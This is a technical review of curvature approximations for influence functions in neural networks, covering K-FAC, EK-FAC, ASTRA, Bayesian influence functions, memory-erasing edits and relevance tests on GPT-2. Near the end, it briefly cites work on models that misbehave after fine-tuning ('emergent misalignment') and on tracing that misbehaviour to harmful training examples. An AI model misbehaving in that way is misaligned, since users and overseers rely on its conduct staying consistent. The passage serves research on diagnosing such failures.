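A split-half test, like the one described earlier for influence scores, could compare the results at three levels:

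- the overlap between matching eigenvectors;
- the overlap between the top-tenth spans, and between the edited weight matrices;
- the passages that the two edited models still recite, and their accuracy on each task.

If the theory above is right, many corresponding eigenvectors would differ between the two fits, while their spans and the edited matrices would agree closely. Similar overall recitation rates in the two edited models would support the general claim about memorisation. But each edit could leave 16% of the quotes intact with only a few in common. In that case, one fitted basis could not explain why a particular quote survived.

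### Leaving out the gradient covariance

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, also look for the part of a weight matrix that holds a memory, but they use only activations. They collect target inputs, such as questions about facts to be forgotten, and reference inputs that the model should still handle normally. Let Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ be the sums of xxᵀ over the target and reference inputs to a layer. Their estimate of the memory is

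W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†,

where † is the pseudo-inverse. To erase the memory, they subtract a multiple of W⁺ from W. If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors and target inputs supply three quarters of the squared activation along one of them, then W⁺ contains three quarters of W's response to that direction.

Kwon and colleagues show that subtracting W⁺ is equivalent to a step of curvature-corrected gradient descent if the K-FAC approximation holds and S is a multiple of the identity, meaning that every output direction has the same curvature. The formula for W⁺ doesn't require this assumption about S, but interpreting W⁺ in terms of curvature does. Kwon and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that task-specific gradients are unavailable for a finished model. But Merullo and colleagues computed S for finished models by sampling labels.

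Assuming that S is a multiple of the identity removes all the sampling noise in its eigenvectors and relative eigenvalues. This is the same as shrinking S all the way to its mean eigenvalue (ρ = 1). It could help when there is very little data, because S is often the noisier of the two estimates. With hundreds of thousands of effective tokens, sampling noise alone would rarely justify so much shrinkage.

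Using only the input covariance introduces a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose two output directions have eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 in S. For the same input direction, K-FAC gives one component 100 times the curvature of the other, so an edit could keep the sharp component and remove the flat one. An input-only method has to scale both by the same factor, so it can't isolate a memory that uses a common input direction but a rarely used output direction. Kwon and colleagues note that a more realistic S would restore output-side weighting, but they don't test one, so their results don't show how much the assumption about S reduces accuracy.

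Noise also remains in the activation covariance. If there are no more inputs than dimensions and the inputs are linearly independent, the formula perfectly separates target inputs from reference inputs, even if the labels are random. With ten independent inputs per dimension and a random tenth labelled as targets, W⁺ would contain about 19% of the response to those targets but only 10% of the response to new inputs. Testing on new examples is therefore essential when the dataset for a concept is small.

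On TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget facts about invented authors, the method scored 0.82 overall with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.95 for the best method that used further training. A similar formula with damping in place of the pseudo-inverse scored 0.66. Kwon and colleagues suspect that damping distorts directions already measured well from the sample. But the method reached 0.82 with a different edit strength for each weight matrix. With one strength for all of them, it scored 0.70, so most of its advantage over damping may have come from setting the strengths separately.

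## Experiments with better and worse curvature estimates

A more accurate curvature estimate need not give better explanations, because influence scores also depend on other approximations. To test whether it does, some researchers compare the scores with the results of retraining, some check whether the top-ranked training examples are relevant to the query, and some measure how much the scores change when the curvature estimate changes. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

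### Early tests of EK-FAC

Before Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to large language models in 2023, they tested it on much smaller networks, where they could compute the PBRF by further training. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF better than gradient dot products did, and about as well as those from LiSSA, the random iterative solver. EK-FAC was also much faster, because one fit can be reused for every query, whereas LiSSA must be run separately for each. The test mainly measured the quality of the curvature estimate, because its target was the PBRF.

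Ruis and colleagues (2024) tested EK-FAC against retraining in small fine-tuning experiments. Removing the training documents that EK-FAC scored highest and training again hurt the model more than removing the same number of random documents. This test checks only the top of the ranking, and random removal is an easy baseline to beat, so the result doesn't show how accurate the curvature estimate has to be.

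### Four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of curvature errors directly. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For networks this small they could compute the exact Hessian, and they then introduced the usual approximations one at a time:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix.
2. Ignore curvature between different layers.
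3. Replace each layer's block with its EK-FAC approximation.
4. Replace EK-FAC's re-estimated eigenvalues with K-FAC's products.

The team tested each curvature estimate by its agreement with retraining, measured by LDS. For each type of network, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data. LDS was highest with the exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, lower when layers were treated separately, lower still with EK-FAC, and lowest with K-FAC.

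To measure the curvature error, they multiplied each training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. The networks had eight layers of width 16. The next table shows how much each of the four steps contributed to the total error and the total drop in LDS.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
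|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The last two steps caused 85–92% of the curvature error at every stage of training, but a much smaller share of the LDS loss. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs it hardly mattered, as expected when the network fits its training data well. These shares don't show the size of the total LDS loss, which was smaller by 1,000 epochs because the five methods then had similar LDS.

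Part of the mismatch may arise because the error measure mostly reflects eigenvalues that are estimated too small. Suppose a gradient lies along one eigenvector of the Hessian. The squared error is (10 − 1)² = 81 if the estimated eigenvalue is ten times too small, but only (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is ten times too large. LDS depends on all the directions that the query and the training examples share, including those that get too little weight because their eigenvalues are overestimated.

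The approximations also got worse in deeper networks, where more of the curvature linked different layers and EK-FAC's top eigenvectors overlapped less with those of each layer's exact block. EK-FAC therefore remained less accurate than the exact blocks.

Hong and colleagues varied the training time, depth and width of the networks, but not the fitting sample. Widening the layers from 32 to 128 units with the same 1,617 images raised the aspect ratio of a hidden layer's activation covariance from about 0.02 to 0.08, and LDS changed little. This is weak evidence about sampling error, because they compared the approximations with an exact Hessian computed from the same training images, so an approximation that reproduced all the sampling noise in those images would have had zero error.

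They also ignored every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0001 instead of using damping, and did not test other cutoffs. They acknowledge that the methods might rank differently for transformers or larger networks.

### An error bound that leaves out the eigenvectors

In principle, one can calculate how far an EK-FAC error changes the corrected query gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, bound the change by

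‖(Λ + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ̂ + λI)⁻¹‖ × ‖q‖,

where q is the query gradient, Λ holds the true eigenvalues and Λ̂ holds EK-FAC's. They point out that this error is fixed once the fit is complete.

The derivation assumes that EK-FAC has exactly the right eigenvectors, which is unlikely in a deep network or with a small fitting sample. For example, suppose a two-dimensional curvature matrix has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, and an estimate has the same eigenvalues but is rotated by 10 degrees. The bound gives an error of zero. But without damping, the estimated inverse gives the true sharp direction a weight of about 0.1 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.4, four times the correct value of 0.1, because the rotation mixes in some of the flat direction's weight of 10.

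### ASTRA: EK-FAC as a starting point

If EK-FAC's error is fixed after fitting, more computation at query time can't reduce it. Iterative solvers can keep improving, but they are slow. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. (This is a different team from Wang, Deng and colleagues, who studied damping.)

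The goal is to find the vector x that solves (G + λI)x = q, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. A simple solver starts with a guess and repeats

x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − q],

where α is a step size. The expression in square brackets is how far the current guess is from satisfying the equation. Nobody has to store G, because software can multiply it by a vector directly.

In a direction where G has eigenvalue σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(σ + λ). The sharpest direction limits the step size, so the error shrinks slowly in flat directions. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, λ is 0.001 and α is 0.9, the error in a very flat direction shrinks by 0.09% per step and takes about 5,100 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

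ASTRA multiplies each step by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC estimate P:

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(Gₖ + λI)x − q].

Here Gₖ is an estimate of G from a fresh random batch of training examples. The update takes larger steps in flat directions and smaller steps in sharp ones. If the solver starts from zero and α is 1, the first step gives exactly the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps improve on it.

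Errors in P need not affect the final answer. With the exact G, x stops changing only when the expression in brackets is zero, and that expression does not contain P. The random batches make x fluctuate around the solution, but each batch is independent of the current x, so on average x follows the same path as it would with the exact G. The team reduced the step size over time in its main experiments, which makes the fluctuations smaller.

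### How a noisy fit slows the solver

The effect of a small fitting sample on the solver's speed is easiest to calculate for a full covariance matrix. Suppose G is exact, there is no damping, and P is a sample covariance from N independent Gaussian vectors whose true covariance is G. In the notation of the section on sample covariances, P = G^(1/2) W G^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance for data whose true covariance is the identity. The speed then depends only on the eigenvalues of W⁻¹, however unequal the eigenvalues of G are.

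For d/N = 0.5, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives eigenvalues of W⁻¹ between about 0.34 and 12. With a step size of 0.1, the slowest-shrinking part of the error falls by about 3.4% per step and reaches 1% of its starting value after about 130 steps. For d/N = 0.1, a step size of 0.5 reaches the same level after about 14 steps. Noise that would distort a direct inverse only adds some steps here.

A fitting sample that misses a sharp direction is more harmful. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 1, the estimate is 0 and λ is 0.001. ASTRA's steps in that direction are then about 1,000 times too large, so the solver diverges unless α is below about 0.002. At that step size, even directions whose curvature is correct in P take about 2,300 steps to come within 1% of the solution. The fitting sample still has to be large enough to find the sharp directions.

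The source of the batches also matters, because the solver converges toward the curvature of the data they come from. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues draw them from the training set. If every batch came from a small fitting sample instead, ASTRA would accurately invert that sample's curvature, including its noise.

### ASTRA's agreement with retraining

The team tested ASTRA on two regression datasets, three sets of digit or clothing images, a ResNet-9 image classifier and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They measured its performance with LDS, using 100 random halves of each training set. For GPT-2 alone, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

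ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its influence scores typically had an LDS of around 0.5. Averaging the scores over models trained with different random seeds (ensembling) often raised this to 0.6. The largest improvement was for ResNet-9, where ensembled ASTRA reached 0.6 compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. K-FAC needs additional assumptions to handle ResNet-9's convolution layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image.

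Ensembling also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On the clothing images, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after ensembling, which suggests that randomness in training had been hiding the benefit of a better inverse. A study that uses a single model could therefore underestimate how much curvature matters.

These gains probably come mostly from removing structural errors. The paper describes EK-FAC fitting as a pass over the whole training set, which also defines G, so the fitted A is the exact activation covariance of that set. S has some extra noise because it depends on sampled labels, usually one per input. Fitting EK-FAC on a small part of the training set might lead to larger gains from ASTRA, but the starting point would also be worse.

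ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and the same step size worked in all four settings used for a close comparison with the simple solver. The simple solver's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS was very sensitive to the choice. But ASTRA still has to solve for each query separately, which could take a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters. The largest model in the experiments was GPT-2.

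### Stopping the solver early

Researchers often stop an iterative solver before it converges. Like stopping training early, this has much the same effect as extra damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that after J steps, the simple solver's result resembles an inverse with damping of λ + 1/(αJ).

For the clothing images, λ was 0.0052 and the best step size for the simple solver was 0.1. Stopping after 200 steps would add 0.05 to the damping, making it about ten times as large as intended. With a step size of 1, which was best for the digits, stopping after 200 steps would only double the damping.

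This makes comparisons between EK-FAC and iterative solvers hard to interpret. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) sets λ to 0.0001 for every method and runs LiSSA for 500 to 10,000 steps with a scaling factor of 0.001. If that factor acts as the step size, even the longest run adds damping of 0.1, a thousand times the stated λ. In some public comparisons, LiSSA may also have done worse than plain dot products because it had not converged.

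Stopping ASTRA early, by contrast, gives an answer between the EK-FAC one and the exact one, so the result still contains some of the error in P.

Another experiment tested whether flat directions matter for attribution. Using a λ of 0.0001 on digits and clothing images, the team kept only the part of the solution in sharp directions, where EK-FAC's eigenvalue exceeded a threshold. This lowered LDS substantially. As the solver ran, LDS kept rising after the sharp directions had converged, because the flat ones were still improving.

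This result is evidence against treating flat directions as mostly noise, as Granziol and Baskerville do for optimisers. The two findings may still be compatible, because the ASTRA experiment used curvature from the whole training set, where flat directions affect how the model responds to deleting examples. When the curvature is fitted on a small sample, the same directions could be too noisy to help.

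### Bayesian influence functions

Another approach avoids inverting a matrix altogether. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* starts from the trained parameters θ₀ and draws many nearby settings of the weights, w, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2)‖w − θ₀‖²).

Parameter settings with a low training loss are more likely to be drawn, and γ controls how strongly the draws stay near θ₀. The influence of an example is minus the covariance, across draws, between the example's loss and the query's loss. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on the example should lower the query's loss.

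The covariance appears because giving example z a little extra weight ε multiplies the probability of each draw w by exp(−εL(z, w)), or about 1 − εL(z, w), so draws on which z has a high loss become less likely. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the average query loss changes by about −ε times the covariance between the query loss and the loss on z.

When the training loss is close to quadratic around θ₀, the draws are approximately normal with covariance (nH + γI)⁻¹, where n is the number of training examples and H is the average Hessian. If the losses of the example and the query are also nearly linear, with gradients g and q, their covariance is

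gᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹q = (1/n) × gᵀ(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹q.

This is the link to damping mentioned earlier, with λ = γ/n. In practice, users also multiply the training loss by a constant β, which changes λ to γ/(nβ). If the losses curve noticeably within the range of the draws, the covariance also includes effects that a single gradient and Hessian do not capture.

The method uses no Kronecker structure or separate fitting sample, and it works with any type of layer. Its sampling noise comes from the finite number of draws. With N independent draws from a normal distribution, the variance of an estimated score follows the earlier formula for a sample of gradients, with draws in place of gradients. For gradients, the formula was accurate only when d/N was small, because the estimated covariance had to be inverted. The covariance of the weights is already the inverse curvature, so the formula is exact for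 draws, even with far fewer draws than weights.

With 1,000 independent draws, a normalised score must exceed about 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise. Ranking ordinary examples is harder. Suppose the training gradients have covariance H. Their average self-influence is then the effective dimension D, and the noise variance of a typical score is at least D/N times the variance of the true scores. If D is 10,000 and N is 1,000, the estimated scores would have a correlation of at most about 0.3 with the true ones. A larger γ lowers D and reduces the noise, but it also changes what the score means, as ordinary damping does.

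In practice, the paper generates draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a gradient step on a random batch, pulls the weights toward θ₀ and adds random noise. Consecutive draws are therefore correlated, as tokens in a document are, so the effective number of draws is smaller than N. The draws can also come from a somewhat wrong distribution, which is a bias that more draws would not remove. The paper notes that standard convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks.

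The paper reports that its method matched the best classical influence functions at predicting the results of retraining, and that the method's LDS was stable across a wide range of settings. For an image classifier, the method also picked many of the same top training images as EK-FAC. That agreement is only qualitative, but the two methods have very different errors, so noise in one fitting sample is unlikely to explain why an image ranks highly in both.

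EK-FAC usually takes less compute than sampling model weights when there are many queries, because each draw of weights requires computing the loss on every training example and query under consideration. Sampling is more efficient for a few queries, or for the influence of each token on every other token, because the same draws provide all the covariances at once.

### A test of relevance with controlled data

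In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples are relevant to a query. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, on GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. All three methods used compressed gradients and scaled them to unit length.

The team chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and found the training sentences that contained it. They then trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, because the removed sentences were probably responsible for the correct answers.

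Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The team ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, then reported the percentage of the top ten that contained the property. Although the experiment included retraining, this percentage measures relevance, because nobody compared the influence scores with the effects of removing particular sentences.

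K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For the largest models, up to 86% of the sentences the best methods found were relevant for one construction, but at most 51% for two others, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no model, reached 100% for reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most other tasks.

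A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the influence scores were wrong. Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant. For the example above, "The boy hurt his knee" would count as a miss, although it could help a model learn which pronoun to use. The sentences that most affect a model can also differ from those a linguist would choose.

Another comparison changed only the form of K-FAC. The next table gives the average percentage of relevant sentences in the top ten for each of the four forms.

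| Curvature estimate | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| K-FAC | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC, with A and S damped separately | 52.7% | 54.1% |

Re-estimating the eigenvalues made almost no difference, and the rankings with and without it had correlations of at least 0.97. But in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, EK-FAC was clearly better than K-FAC at predicting the results of retraining. Unit-length scaling, compression and the much larger training set could all have reduced the difference, or relevance in the top ten may not be sensitive enough to show it.

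The figures in the last row are probably lower because separate damping adds curvature, as described in the section on damping. The team used this version in the main experiments because it is faster.

For 16 questions per construction, the team also scored the sentences without random projection, using a low-rank approximation of each query gradient. The rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from projected gradients, yet the percentage of relevant sentences was at most 6 points below that of the best method. Two methods can evidently disagree about most of the ranking and still place similarly relevant sentences in the top ten, so a relevance test could easily miss the effects of noise in the curvature estimate.

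### When plain gradient similarity does as well

Sindlinger and colleagues found that gradient similarity was the weakest method for pretraining, but they also cite evidence that it often matches EK-FAC. That evidence comes from *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jaburi and colleagues about models that behave badly after fine-tuning.

Such a tie could have several causes. Heavy damping makes EK-FAC scores similar to gradient dot products, and so does a query that lies mostly in directions of similar curvature. Noise in the curvature estimate can also cancel the benefit of the correction, as in the earlier example with twice as many dimensions as samples. The fine-tuning data may also contain a distinctive group of harmful examples that any reasonable method would find.

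If noise is responsible, a larger fitting sample should make EK-FAC better than gradient similarity, but if the task is too easy, a larger sample would not help. A result at a single sample size cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### The missing test of sample size

No published experiment appears to vary only the size of the fitting sample and measure the effect on influence scores, although one may exist in an appendix or a less prominent paper. The next table lists what several of the closest studies changed instead.

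| Study | Test | What changed | Data for the curvature estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Retraining | Approximation, training time, depth, width | 1,617 training images |
| Wang, Nguyen and colleagues | Retraining | EK-FAC or ASTRA, number of solver steps | The whole training set |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Relevance | Method, damping, amount of training data | 5 million sentences, or 500,000 in the K-FAC comparison |
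| Dai and colleagues | Agreement between scores | Real or sampled labels | 8,192 sentences for both |

The K-FAC comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of sample size. For the version of K-FAC in their main experiments, the percentage of relevant sentences differed by at most 4 percentage points between the runs with 500,000 and 5 million sentences. But they used the same sentences for fitting and scoring, so the smaller run also had a tenth as many candidates to rank. This difference could have hidden or exaggerated any effect of the change in the curvature estimate.

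Both samples were also large enough that the theory predicts little difference. The widest layers of GPT-2 medium have 4,096 dimensions. Even if each sentence counts as only one independent sample, d/N is about 0.008 for the smaller sample and 0.0008 for the larger. A stricter test would include a sample of only a few thousand sentences, where d/N approaches 1.

*Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) examines which examples to use for influence estimates. It compares random samples with samples chosen by their features or by the model's outputs, for image classifiers and five types of influence function. It also reports the standard deviation of the results, so it is partly a test of stability. It mainly compares ways of choosing examples rather than sample sizes.

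Changing the dimension with the amount of data fixed also changes the aspect ratio. The ASTRA experiments included tuning TRAK's projection size for ResNet-9 over values from 128 to 20,480, with 3,072 training images. The best size was 512, which gives an aspect ratio of 0.17. This fits the theory that a large projection makes the inverse noisy, but a larger projection also keeps more of the gradient, so the experiment doesn't isolate sampling noise.

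A direct test would require little new training, because the retrained models in an existing LDS benchmark do not depend on the curvature estimate and could be reused. Researchers would refit A, S and Λ on samples of different sizes, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sequences, and keep the network, queries, candidates and λ the same. Repeating each fit on separate text, as in the split-half test, would show how much of any change in LDS comes from noise. If LDS stopped improving as the sample grew and EK-FAC still did worse than ASTRA, the remaining gap would be due to structural error.
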